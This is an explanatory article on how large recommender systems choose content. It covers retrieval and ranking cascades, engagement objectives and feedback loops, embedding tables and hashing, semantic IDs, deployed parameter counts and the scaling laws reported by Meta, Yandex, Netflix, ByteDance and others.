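# The size of recommendation models and the engagement objectives they optimise

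## How a recommender system chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large collection to show one person next. Items can be videos, posts, songs, products, accounts to follow or advertisements. Amazon launched the first widely known large online recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Recommenders became central to social media platforms only in the 2010s. A single app now tends to run several, such as one for the main feed and others for suggested accounts and ads, and they may be optimised for different goals.

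The main difficulty is choosing from so many items so quickly. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling New Frontiers*, put the pool at millions to billions of items, too many for a model to evaluate closely while a user waits. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) gives the load at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, as more than 400,000 requests a second, with less than half a second to answer each. Nearly every large system therefore uses a cascade, in which a fast, rough model discards almost all the items and slower, better models evaluate the rest.

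### One request, from tap to feed

Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, a public description that the company updated in November 2025, lists the steps that determine what a person sees when they open Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. The system gathers reels from accounts the person follows and reels similar to ones they recently engaged with. A lightweight model cuts this pool to about 100. Other processes remove reels that may break Instagram's rules or that the company will not recommend. Further models predict how the person would react to each remaining reel. The system then combines these predictions into one score per reel and shows the reels in order of score.

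The first cut has the name retrieval, or candidate generation. It cannot afford to examine any video closely, and a common shortcut is the embedding: a list of learned numbers that stands for a user or an item. Suppose, with only two numbers each, that a user has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a cooking video has (0.8, 0.2) and a football clip has (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the lists position by position and adding up gives 0.74 for the cooking video and 0.18 for the clip, so the cooking video goes through. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and nobody decides that the first one means cooking. Training finds values that fit what people watched. Each such value is a parameter, meaning a number inside a model that training sets; the 0.9 in the example is one. (In the largest recommenders, most parameters are in tables of embeddings.)

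Ranking comes next, and the system can use more computation on each item. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes both retrieval and ranking as predictions from a person's history: retrieval predicts which item the person will respond to next, and ranking predicts what the person will do with a particular item. For Reels, Meta lists predictions such as how likely the person is to comment, to reshare, to follow the author, to stop watching within three seconds, or to watch more of a reel than 95% of the people who watched reels of the same length. These are all predictions of engagement, which is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies, shares and return visits. If someone watches a clip twice and regrets it the next morning, the system records only the viewing.

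The system sorts the list by giving each item a ranking score, usually a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of different actions. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 10. A video with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.20. A video with a 15% chance of a like but only a 0.2% chance of a comment scores 0.17, so it ranks lower even though more people would like it. Real probabilities are about this small. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, people engage with less than 1% of recommended items on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. These systems are poor at predicting what one person will do with one post, but across millions of people their predictions are accurate enough to redirect a lot of attention.

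The remaining steps are filtering and assembly, which companies carry out at different points. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a light model on Facebook's video tab preselects about 1,000 videos, the system scores the top 200, and integrity checks come last. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited the code that X released in 2025, found filters both before and after ranking. In that code, the system starts from about 1,700 posts, drops any that are more than 48 hours old or that the person has already seen, and mixes the ranked posts with about twenty other modules, including advertisements and suggested accounts. X published newer code in May 2026, in which a model based on its chatbot Grok does the ranking. TikTok also checks neighbouring videos for similarity, and if several top-ranked clips use the same sound, the system swaps some of them out.

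Some companies are moving from cascades to generative recommenders, which treat a person's history as a sequence and predict the next item or action, much as a language model predicts the next word. By June 2025, one such model was handling about a quarter of the requests in Kuaishou's main apps. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a live test at Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, in which a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the ranking models behind them. The model still has one part that proposes tracks and another that scores them. Cascades remain common in industry, according to *Gryphon-v2* (2026), a report on a closely related Yandex model.

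A chronological feed orders posts by time, newest first, instead of using predictions. The posts usually come from accounts the person follows, as in the "Following" option in Reels. This is the natural baseline for studying the effects of ranking, but it isn't neutral, because it favours accounts that post often. People rarely reach the end of a feed (Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs), so an account that posts ten times a day takes space from an account that posts once. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, warn that chronological order rewards behaviour close to spam.

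### How a reaction changes the next prediction

The person on Reels watches the third video to the end and swipes past the fourth after a second. In a typical system, software logs both reactions and joins each one to the inputs the model used to choose that video: the user, the video, the recent history and the time of day. Each joined record is a training example. *Monolith* (2022) describes this step at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, where every request carries a unique key so that a reaction that arrives late can still be matched to its request.

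Training then compares the reaction with the prediction and calculates a loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. For a yes-or-no event such as a click, the standard loss is −ln(p) if the click happened and −ln(1−p) if it did not, where p is the probability the model gave to a click. If the user clicks, the loss is 1.61 for a prediction of 20% and 0.22 for a prediction of 80%. The training procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and the system copies the new values to the model that answers live requests.

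All this takes minutes. *TWIN* (2023) reports that at Kuaishou a log entry reached training in under eight minutes and the live model received new parameters every five minutes. Yandex Music needs a median of 45 minutes, partly because it first collects a listening session over a 15-minute window. Short video suits quick learning because users leave a clip within a minute on average. Live streams are harder because a viewer may stay for 30 or 80 minutes. *Moment&Cross* (2024) describes how Kuaishou reports a viewer's first positive reactions every 30 seconds instead of waiting for the viewer to leave. Kuaishou produces tens of billions of training records a day, according to *MISS* (2025). The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half of the videos leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

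The model is trained on people's reactions to the items it chose to show them, which creates a feedback loop. This skews the data, and collecting more of it in the same way does not correct the skew. If the model predicts that someone dislikes a kind of video, it stops showing that kind, so the system collects no evidence that could correct a wrong prediction. People also pay more attention to items at the top of the feed, so clicks there are partly a result of the model's ranking. Engineers counter these problems with exploration, which means showing some items whose appeal to the person is still uncertain.

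Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, observed the loop in a randomised experiment on a major short-video platform. The platform wanted people to sleep more, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it raised the ranking scores, for a treated group only, of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the platform ended the boost.

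Luo and colleagues attribute the rise in use to the model having shown some users too little celebrity content. Because these users rarely saw any, their ordinary behaviour produced no data that would have corrected the model. The higher scores made the celebrity videos more likely to reach their feeds. The users responded, and after training on those responses the model showed them more celebrity content of other kinds. Randomisation provides strong evidence that use rose, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. It comes from patterns in the logs, such as the shift in the mix of content after the campaign, and a week of later nights may also have left people with a habit unrelated to the model. The researchers treat the extra viewing as demand that the platform had failed to notice. That may be right, but the campaign was meant to reduce this same viewing.

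### Training loss, ranking score and company metric

The phrase "optimises for engagement" can mean any of three things, and mixing them up causes much confusion.

The training loss measures only how accurately the model predicts clicks, so this step doesn't favour videos that get clicks. If the model predicts a 20% chance of a click and the user doesn't click, the loss is low, at 0.22. It is the same if the model predicts an 80% chance and the user clicks.

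The system's preference for clicks comes from the formula for the ranking score, which it uses to sort the candidates from highest to lowest. A different formula could use the same predictions for another purpose. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails flourished. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time. The problem was ranking by predicted clicks, even though the predictions themselves may have been perfectly accurate.

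The company uses its metric to decide which version of the system to keep. Engineers test a new model with an A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get a different version. For example, 1% of users might get the new ranking model for two weeks while the company compares their daily minutes with everyone else's. If the metric rises, the company usually ships the new version. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, 2025) acknowledges that "no single ground-truth signal can fully capture user satisfaction", but reports the success of a new Kuaishou ranking model as a 1.39% increase in time spent in the app and a 0.196% rise in a seven-day measure called user Lifetime. Gains this small count as substantial on an app with hundreds of millions of daily users.

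In training, one part of the Yandex Music model learns to predict the next track, and another learns to reproduce the scores of a larger "teacher" model. In use, the system ranks tracks by its own scores. Yandex judged the result by the number of active users, which rose by 4.53% in the A/B test, while listening time rose by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%. The training examples have no "active user" label, so this metric influences the model through engineers, who try variants and keep the ones that raise it.

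Some newer systems separate loss and score less clearly. Kuaishou's OneRec adds reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. OneRec's ratings come from a reward system built on predicted reactions, so training shifts the parameters towards videos that score well instead of rewarding accuracy alone.

### Why attention is worth money, and where recommenders work differently

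A platform funded by advertising sells its users' attention. When users spend more time in the app, they see more ads and produce more data for targeting those ads, and both raise revenue. Moehring and colleagues add that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, so the engineers who choose between two versions of a model also have an incentive to increase usage.

Companies also optimise for engagement because they can measure it for every item within seconds. A company may sincerely want satisfied users who are still there in five years, but it has no good way to trace that outcome back to the decision to show one particular video. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls engagement a proxy for the company's larger goals, and much of the argument about recommenders is about how good a proxy it is.

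Shops can measure their goal more directly, because a purchase is both a user's reaction and revenue for the shop. *OneMall* (2026), which describes the recommender for Kuaishou's shopping service, reports gains in gross merchandise value (the total value of goods sold) of 14.7% for product cards, 10.3% for short videos and 4.9% for live streams.

Music listeners let the stream play while they do something else, so most of the feedback is plays and skips, with an occasional like. They often want to hear the same song again, whereas few people want to see the same news clip twice. The recommender has to balance familiar tracks, which keep people listening today, against new favourites, whose benefits appear only over months. Spotify also has to build playlists whose songs fit together, and it relies more on analysing the music itself and less on user behaviour than social platforms do.

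Netflix, a subscription video service, at first predicted how many stars out of five a customer would give a film. In 2006 it offered a million dollars for a better prediction, and it has since moved to a more complex approach. A subscription removes the direct link between minutes watched and ads sold, but the company still has an interest in usage. Yandex Music, for example, is a subscription service, and the first number it looked at was how many people came back to listen.

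## Where the parameters are: embedding tables and dense networks

A recommender stores its embeddings in tables, with one row of numbers for each user, video, creator or other identifier. The numbers in these embedding tables are the model's sparse parameters, and each prediction uses only a tiny share of them. The dense parameters are in the neural network that processes the rows, and every prediction uses most of them. When a company announces a recommender with a trillion parameters, almost all of them are in the embedding tables.

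### From an identifier to a probability

*Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere et al., 2019) describes Facebook's DLRM, a design whose short name is also used for a family of models.

An identifier such as video 48,213 is only a label, so arithmetic on it would be meaningless. The model instead uses the number as an address and fetches row 48,213 of the video table. Mathematically, the table is a matrix W, and to get row i, the lookup multiplies W by a list that has a 1 in position i and a 0 everywhere else. The word "sparse" refers to the zeros in that list.

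A viewing history contains many identifiers, so the model fetches a row for each and combines the rows with weights. If a person's last three videos have the rows (0.7, 0.3), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), equal weights give their average, (0.6, 0.4). Averaging loses the order in which the person watched the videos, whereas generative recommenders keep the rows separate and in order. Quantities such as a video's length or the person's past click rate are already numbers, so they need no table. A small network converts them into a list of the same length as an embedding, such as (0.5, 0.3).

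The model now has four short lists: the user's row (0.9, 0.1), the cooking video's row (0.8, 0.2), the history and the converted quantities. For each pair of lists, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products, as retrieval did with the user and the video. This gives six results. The user and the video give 0.74 again, and the history and the video give 0.56. A second network takes these six results and the converted quantities and outputs one number, x. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns x into a probability. If x is −2.2, the predicted chance of a click is 10%. A model that also predicts comments, shares and skips has an output for each.

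If the person clicks, training changes the dense parameters and only the few embedding rows that the model read. A row therefore changes only on requests that involve its user or video, so the row of a video that nobody has seen keeps its random starting values.

Naumov and colleagues tested their model on a week of ad clicks from the advertising company Criteo. The model took 13 numerical inputs and 26 kinds of identifier, used embedding rows of 16 numbers, and had about 540 million parameters. The layer sizes in the paper imply that its two dense networks account for fewer than half a million parameters, or about 0.1% of the total.

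### Ten billion rows

Zhai and colleagues illustrate the problem of scale with a table for 10 billion identifiers and 512 numbers per row:

10,000,000,000 × 512 = 5.12 trillion parameters

Adam, the training method in the example, stores two running averages for every parameter and uses them to set the size of each adjustment. With the parameter itself, that makes three 4-byte numbers, or 12 bytes per parameter and about 60 terabytes in all. (The model Meta deployed was smaller, at 1.5 trillion parameters.) Meta cut the fast GPU memory needed from 12 bytes per parameter to 2 by moving the averages to slower, ordinary memory and using a version of Adam that uses less memory.

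The longest history in the tests had 8,192 entries. If every entry has its own row, the model reads about 4.2 million numbers (8,192 × 512) to make one prediction, which is less than a millionth of the table. Doubling the table to 20 billion identifiers would add another 5.12 trillion parameters, but the model would still read the same amount for that prediction.

*Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), which describes a training system from Kuaishou, puts the embedding layer at more than 99.99% of the parameters in the largest models. It estimates that, in the extreme case, the embedding tables are ten million times as large as the dense network, while the network does ten million times as much computation. Training systems therefore handle the two parts differently. According to *NestPipe* (2026), they split the tables across machines but give every machine a full copy of the network.

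A recommender's total parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, because the count depends mostly on how many things the engineers chose to give rows in the embedding tables. Many systems give combinations of identifiers their own rows. A thousand cities and a thousand topics need 2,000 rows, but a table of every city-and-topic pair needs a million. Wider rows also raise the total, but *Compress, Cross and Scale* (2026) notes that widening them does not necessarily improve recommendations in proportion.

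The total number of parameters does not determine how much memory the model needs. *TGR* (2026), a report on a recommender at the Chinese company Tencent, describes storing each parameter in 8 bits, which saves about 70% of the space without changing the number of parameters. Tencent then roughly halves that number by letting identifiers share rows.

### Sharing rows

New videos arrive every minute and memory is limited, so many systems do not reserve a row for every identifier. They use a hash function, a rule that turns any identifier into a row number in a scrambled but repeatable way. Sometimes two identifiers are assigned the same row, so two very different users can share one embedding.

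Identifiers can collide often even when a table has more rows than identifiers. In *Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) hashed 150 million user identifiers into 200 million rows at Meta, and nearly 30% collided. If n identifiers fall at random into m rows, the expected share of empty rows is e^(−n/m), which here is e^(−0.75), or 47%. The 150 million users therefore occupy only about 106 million rows, and about 44 million of them land on a row that is already taken. Even with 500 million rows, 13.6% of users collided.

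Sharing parameters between embeddings does little harm on one well-known benchmark. In *The trade-offs of model size in large recommendation models*, Desai and Shrivastava (2022) started with a DLRM that predicts clicks in a much larger log of Criteo ads. Its embedding tables take up 100 GB (more than 25 billion parameters), and the rest of the model takes up 10 MB. Desai and Shrivastava replaced the tables with a single shared array of 10 MB. Each embedding is made of chunks from hashed positions in that array, so two identifiers may share a chunk but rarely a whole embedding.

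The compressed model still reached the benchmark's target, an AUC of 0.8025. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click.) It needed about 4.5 times as many training steps, but the tables no longer had to be spread over several GPUs, so each step ran more than four times as fast and total training time rose by only 4%. A model compressed by a factor of 100,000 had not reached the target after 15 passes through the data.

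A target of this kind is only a minimum, though, and the full-size model might have scored higher with as many training steps. Desai and Shrivastava report actual scores for a smaller Criteo dataset, on which 1,000-fold compression reduced AUC little or not at all. At 10,000-fold, AUC fell in all six model designs, by 0.0006 to 0.0057. Lian and colleagues write that even a 0.1% drop in accuracy costs a noticeable amount of revenue, so these small declines may matter.

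Desai and Shrivastava also offer a theorem to explain why so few numbers are enough. If an error of ε is tolerable when the network takes the dot product of an embedding and a vector of length 1, a table with n rows of d numbers needs memory of the order of max(d², d·log n)/ε², which barely grows as rows are added. But the theorem assumes that the table's largest singular value, which measures how strongly the rows line up in any one direction, stays bounded. If every row has length 1, the squares of the d singular values add up to n, so the largest square is at least n/d. It therefore grows with the table and cancels the saving, which makes the experiment much better evidence than the theorem.

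Instead of sharing embeddings at random, Jiang, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Balanced Co-Clustering of Users and Items for Embedding Table Compression*, used past behaviour to group similar users and similar items, and gave each group a common embedding. This removed more than 75% of the embedding parameters. Recall, the share of a person's actual choices that appear in the recommended list, fell by at most 1.85%.

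### What a private row is worth

Although a table can shrink this far, Meta's live results are evidence that the extra parameters are useful. Zhao and colleagues changed the lookup so that when a row is already assigned to another user, the system tries the next rows in turn until it finds a free one, then records which user has it. With 200 million rows and up to 256 attempts, there were no collisions among their 150 million users.

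Zhao and colleagues then used the method in a model that ranks videos for about 3 billion monthly users, with a table of 4 billion rows so that each user had their own row. Of the model's 17 predictions, 14 improved and three stayed the same. The reported gains were small, from 0.09% for skips to 0.38% for shares on a rescaled version of the training loss. But engineers had been tuning this model for years, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to eliminating collisions.

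The two findings are compatible. Most of the numbers in a table may be redundant for predicting ad clicks to a fixed standard, while the part that distinguishes one person from another is still worth storing on a platform with billions of users. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and YouTube, describes models with large tables as "highly effective at memorizing user-item interactions". Memorising here means storing what happened with a particular user or item, such as one person always skipping a certain creator, rather than learning a pattern that holds for people in general.

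Private rows matter for privacy because each one is a numerical summary of one person's reactions. Meta ships the record of which identifier owns which row together with the model, because lookups depend on it. Anyone with access to the whole model could use a row to predict that person's reaction to any video, or to search for people with similar rows, even though nobody could recognise a taste for cooking by looking at the numbers. Deleting the person's log entries does not undo the training that shaped the row, so the company would have to reset the row too, and traces might remain in the dense parameters. Erasing a row is still far easier than removing information spread through a network, because the company can look up where the row is stored.

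Zhao and colleagues already erase rows for items, for a different reason. In their video retrieval model, a post's row expires if the post has not appeared in training for 24 hours, and its creator's row expires after 72 hours. When a new identifier needs space, the system resets an expired row and assigns it to that identifier. New videos therefore no longer start with an unrelated old video's values, and videos less than 48 hours old received 0.83% more impressions. An expired row keeps its old values until a new identifier needs it. None of these tests measured whether an outsider who sees only the recommendations could recover anything about a person.

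### Why language-model counts are different

A language model also has an embedding table, but it is small. Zhai and colleagues point out that a language model's vocabulary is a fixed set of roughly 100,000 word fragments, or tokens, while a recommender must handle billions of constantly changing identifiers. At 512 numbers per row, 100,000 tokens need 51 million parameters, a hundred-thousandth of the 5.12 trillion above. Large language models use wider rows, but most of their parameters are still in the network.

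Some language models divide the network into sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Their total parameter counts also overstate the computation behind one prediction, but by far less than a recommender's total does. One version of PLUM, which adapts Google's Gemini language model to recommend YouTube videos, has about 4.2 billion parameters and uses about 900 million of them, roughly a fifth, for each token. The comparable share for the ten-billion-row table is less than a millionth. Comparing a trillion-parameter recommender with a trillion-parameter language model by total size is therefore close to meaningless. It is fairer to compare their dense parameters or their computation per prediction.

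Two recommenders in one company can differ in the same way. He et al. compared PLUM with YouTube's best production retrieval model, which uses large embedding tables. The neural network made up 0.4% of the parameters in the older model and 90% in PLUM.

### Semantic IDs

PLUM can do without large tables because it identifies each video by a few shared codes, known as a semantic ID. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues developed the method at Google using Amazon product data, in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023). A language model first turns a product's title, price, brand and category into a list of numbers, so that similar products have similar lists. The system finds the nearest match to this list in a codebook of 256 learned reference lists and records the match's position in the codebook as the first code. It then subtracts the matching list from the product's list and repeats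 the search on the remainder with a second codebook, then does the same with a third.

Suppose a product's list is again only two numbers, (0.80, 0.20), and the nearest entry in the first codebook is number 10, (0.70, 0.30). The remainder is (0.10, −0.10). The nearest entry to it in the second codebook might be number 21, (0.12, −0.08), which leaves (−0.02, −0.02) for the third. If the nearest entry there is number 35, the product's codes are (10, 21, 35). A product with the codes (10, 21, 40) is then closely related to it, and one with (10, 23, 32) is more distantly related. A fourth code distinguishes products that share the first three.

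The recommender generates these codes one after another, so the probability of an item is the product of the probabilities of its codes, each given the person's history and the codes before it. Four codes with 256 possible values each need 1,024 rows and can name 256⁴ items, about 4.3 billion. With the 128-number rows that Rajput and colleagues used, the code table has 131,072 parameters, while a table with one row for each of the 4.3 billion items would have about 550 billion.

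The model makes better recommendations when the codes have meaning. When Rajput and colleagues trained a version with random codes of the same length, the share of test cases in which the right product was among the top five fell from 4.5% to 3.0% for beauty products, and from 2.6% to 0.7% for sports equipment. Meaningful codes also help with new products, because they come from a product's description and let the model apply what it has learned from similar products before anyone has reacted to the new one.

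PLUM seems to have widened the range of recommendations on YouTube. He and colleagues counted how many different videos made up 95% of each model's impressions. PLUM's count was 2.6 times the older model's for long videos and 13 times for Shorts, YouTube's short-video format. Users clicked on PLUM's suggestions more often, though they watched the long videos for 28% less time per view. In a live experiment, YouTube added either PLUM's candidates to the pool or the same number of extra candidates from the older model. With PLUM, views were 0.80% higher for long videos and 0.39% higher for Shorts.

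Users have no title or description to encode, so Rajput and colleagues hashed all of them onto 2,000 rows. PLUM's input includes roughly the last 100 videos the person watched. Much of the personal information is then in the viewing history supplied with each request. A company can delete that history without changing the parameters, although the network has still trained on it.

Semantic IDs lose whatever distinguishes an item from similar ones. Two recordings of the same song can have near-identical descriptions even if listeners love one and skip the other. PLUM, a system from He and colleagues, reduces this problem by training the codes to be similar for videos that people often watch together. In a test, PLUM had the right video among its top ten 14.4% of the time with this step and 12.6% without it.

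Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs from a Model-scaling View*, conclude that the codes hold too little information about each item. When they replaced the 77-million-parameter language model that reads the descriptions with an 11-billion-parameter one, the recommendations hardly improved. Models that read the item's text directly did up to 20% better than the best code-based models. Longer codes may not solve the problem. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?*, found that adding codes did not always help and that no single way of making them was best on every dataset. Both studies used public datasets with at most about 110,000 items, whereas YouTube has billions of videos.

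Companies have also begun to use semantic IDs inside conventional ranking models. The tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) lists Google, Kuaishou and Meta among them, and reports better results for new items and more stable embeddings. But the embedding-table rows for users and items still make up most of the parameters in industrial ranking models, according to *TGR*.

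## How large deployed models are and what added size gains

Published parameter counts for recommenders rose 12,000-fold in five years, from 1 billion for a Google model in 2016 to 12 trillion for a Facebook model, according to a history by Lian and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey of 139 systems going back to 1952, found no larger model of any kind. Lian and colleagues also tested their training system's capacity with a 100-trillion-parameter model, but this was not a recommender in use. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size needs 200 terabytes of storage.

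Almost all the parameters in large recommendation models are in embedding tables. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters*, by Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues at Yandex (2026), puts the dense part of such models at tens of millions of parameters at most. Meta deployed a generative recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters in 2024, but the largest encoder that Zhai and colleagues describe (the part that reads a person's history) has about 176 million by the Yandex team's count, or one for every 8,500 in the whole model.

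The networks have since grown. Meta reported in August 2026 that GEM, the model behind ad recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, has trillions of sparse parameters and billions of dense ones. It trains on several thousand GPUs, and its training compute quadrupled in twelve months. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes ByteDance's ranking models for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, with up to 7 billion dense parameters in live use and 15 billion in offline tests on logged data. Yandex and Netflix have each built a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 1 billion parameters. Yandex calls its design ARGUS, and *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes Netflix's.

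| Date | Model | Total parameters | Dense part | Deployed or test only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Google, for YouTube | about 1 billion | not given | deployed | Lian and colleagues; Khrylchenko and colleagues |
| 2021 | Facebook recommender | 12 trillion | not given | live use unclear | Epoch AI |
| 2021 | Persia (Kuaishou) | 100 trillion | under 0.01% | test only | Lian and colleagues |
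| 2024 | Meta's generative recommender | 1.5 trillion | up to about 176 million | deployed | Zhai and colleagues; Khrylchenko and colleagues |
| 2026 | ARGUS (Yandex), medium | about 0.26 billion | 126 million | deployed | Khrylchenko and colleagues |
| 2026 | ARGUS (Yandex), large | about 1.1 billion | 1 billion | test only | Khrylchenko and colleagues |
| 2026 | TokenMixer-Large, advertising | not given | 7 billion | deployed (15 billion in tests) | Jiang and colleagues |
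| 2026 | TokenMixer-Large, shopping | not given | 4 billion | deployed (7 billion in tests) | Jiang and colleagues |
| 2026 | TokenMixer-Large, live streaming | not given | 2 billion | deployed (4 billion in tests) | Jiang and colleagues |
| 2026 | Netflix generative recommender | not given | 1 billion | ran beside the live system; some uses in A/B tests | Xu and colleagues |
| 2026 | GEM (Meta) | trillions | billions | deployed | Meta |

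The companies chose which figures to publish, and they count parameters differently. ByteDance and Netflix leave out their embedding tables, and Meta gives only orders of magnitude for GEM. Epoch AI noted in 2021 that information about commercial systems was hard to find, and that its data included too few recommenders to tell whether they had always been large.

A model with few parameters can still distinguish between individual items. ARGUS covers millions of tracks with an embedding table of only about 500,000 rows, or 130 million parameters. It hashes each track's identifier to three rows and combines them, so two tracks almost never share all three.

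Models with similar dense parameter counts can need very different amounts of computation. Jiang and colleagues compared a plain network of 499 million parameters with a TokenMixer-Large of 501 million. To process 2,048 training examples, the plain network needed 125 trillion arithmetic operations and TokenMixer-Large needed 4.2 trillion, yet TokenMixer-Large predicted purchases better. The researchers attribute the reduction to giving each group of inputs its own small network.

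### The "hundreds of trillions" in VISTA

*Massive Memorization with Hundreds of Trillions of Parameters* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes VISTA, which Meta uses in its video recommendations. The title implies a model far larger than any in the table. The main text never explains what the figure in the title counts, but VISTA's design suggests an answer.

The people in Meta's data had interacted with 7,000 items on average, and processing that many for every request takes a lot of computation. VISTA compresses each person's history in advance into 128 lists of 256 numbers, and is trained to preserve as much of the history as possible. The system stores the lists and refreshes them every two hours, and the ranking model uses them in place of the history.

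That makes 32,768 numbers per person, or about 98 trillion for 3 billion people. Chen and colleagues put the store at between 100 terabytes and 1 petabyte, which would hold 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion numbers at one byte each. So the figure in the title is most likely a count of the numbers in these stored summaries. A network calculates them from each person's history, like any other intermediate result, and the system saves them. Training does not set them individually, so they are not parameters in the usual sense.

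### What the scaling laws say

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction quality to its size or to the amount of data or computation used to train it. Companies want one so that they can estimate how much ten times the hardware would improve predictions before paying for it.

Zhai and colleagues measure ranking quality by normalised entropy (NE), which is the model's average loss divided by the average loss from always predicting the overall rate. If people like 10% of the videos they see, predicting 10% every time gives an average loss of 0.325. A model with an average loss of 0.163 on the same videos has an NE of 0.163/0.325, or 0.50. Lower is better, and a perfect model would score 0.

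For Meta's sequence model, Zhai and colleagues fitted this curve:

NE = 0.549 − 0.0053 ln C

Here C is the computation used for training each day, in quadrillions of operations. Raising C from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers NE from 0.512 to 0.500, and raising it to 100,000 lowers NE to 0.488. Each tenfold increase lowers NE by 0.0053 × ln 10, or about 0.012. Retrieval follows a similar curve. With ten times the computation, the right item appears among the model's top 100 suggestions about 4.5 percentage points more often.

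Zhai and colleagues report that a 0.001 fall in NE generally raises Meta's main metrics by about 0.5%, so the 0.012 fall from ten times the computation would raise them by about 6%. This conversion is rough. When Meta replaced its old ranking model with the new one, NE for the main engagement event fell by 0.0137, which implies a rise of about 7%, but the metric rose 12.4% in the live test. NE for the main consumption event fell by 0.0197, which implies a rise of about 10%, but that metric rose 4.4%.

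Zhai and colleagues call the relationship a power law, although the formulas they print are logarithmic. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the error by the same proportion, whereas under a logarithmic law it cuts the error by the same amount. The choice hardly matters within the tested range. A power law that agrees with the fitted curve at C = 1,000 and C = 1,000,000 differs from it by only about 0.0003 halfway between. Another thousandfold increase would widen the gap to about 0.003, which would matter to a company that tracks error in thousandths. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, so they are a poor guide to which curve would hold at that scale.

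Zhai and colleagues enlarged Meta's previous ranking and retrieval models in several ways, but quality stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters. With little computation, these older models could still perform better than the sequence model, because engineers had spent years choosing their inputs by hand. The sequence model, however, kept improving up to the largest version the researchers could test, which over a year of training would use about as much computation as was used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The length of the history mattered far more than it does in language models, and had to grow along with the network.

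It is less clear that the gains come from Meta's particular network. Zhai and colleagues found that it beat ordinary transformers on Meta's data. Khrylchenko and colleagues tried the same network, with 176 million parameters, in their own system and got practically the same result as with an ordinary transformer of 126 million. The gains seem to come from learning directly from long sequences of behaviour, which both networks do.

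The Yandex researchers also tested the effect of size alone. They took pairs of tracks that a listener had heard close together and responded to differently, and checked how often a ranker put the better-received track first. Adding a transformer's output to Yandex's existing ranker raised this accuracy by 1.35% with 3.2 million parameters, 1.82% with 18.9 million, 2.32% with 126 million and 2.66% with 1 billion. The researchers see a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but each tenfold increase in size added about 0.6 percentage points up to 126 million parameters and only about 0.4 after that.

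In *Kunlun*, a later paper on Meta's ad models, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same logarithmic formula and also call it a power law. They judge a design by the slope of its scaling line, and report that Kunlun's is twice as steep as that of InterFormer, the design it builds on. With 6 billion operations per prediction, Kunlun and InterFormer were each 0.31% better than Wukong, another Meta design. With 180 billion, Kunlun was 0.79% better than Wukong, and InterFormer was 0.50% better. The inputs differed between scales, so comparing the designs at each scale is more reliable than comparing Kunlun's 0.31% lead with its later 0.79% lead. Results of this kind also do not always replicate. Khrylchenko and colleagues could not reproduce the steady gains from added size that Wukong's developers reported.

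### Ceilings and the need for data

A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, but prediction does, because people are only partly predictable. Xu and colleagues looked for the ceiling at Netflix by enlarging the network from 2 million to 1 billion parameters while keeping the data and everything else fixed. Their measure gives a model 1 point if it ranks the right title first, 1/2 if second, 1/4 if fourth, and so on, and takes the average. They fitted this curve to it:

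P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)^(−a)

N is the number of parameters in the network, P₀ is the ceiling, and the constants N₀ and a determine how quickly the curve approaches it. The ceiling depended heavily on the task. For short-term viewing it was 0.604, and the largest models had almost reached it. For long-term taste it was 0.311, but the models were proportionally further below it, so added size could still help. For viewing that depends mostly on timing, such as a new release, the fitted ceiling was 1.075, which is above the maximum possible score of 1.

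Xu and colleagues attribute that last figure to estimation error. The figure also shows how uncertain a fitted ceiling can be. Their curve's errors were 15% to 62% smaller than a logarithmic curve's across the three tasks, but their curve has three adjustable constants rather than two, and an extra constant nearly always improves a fit. The flattening on short-term viewing is more convincing because models within the tested range had come close to the ceiling.

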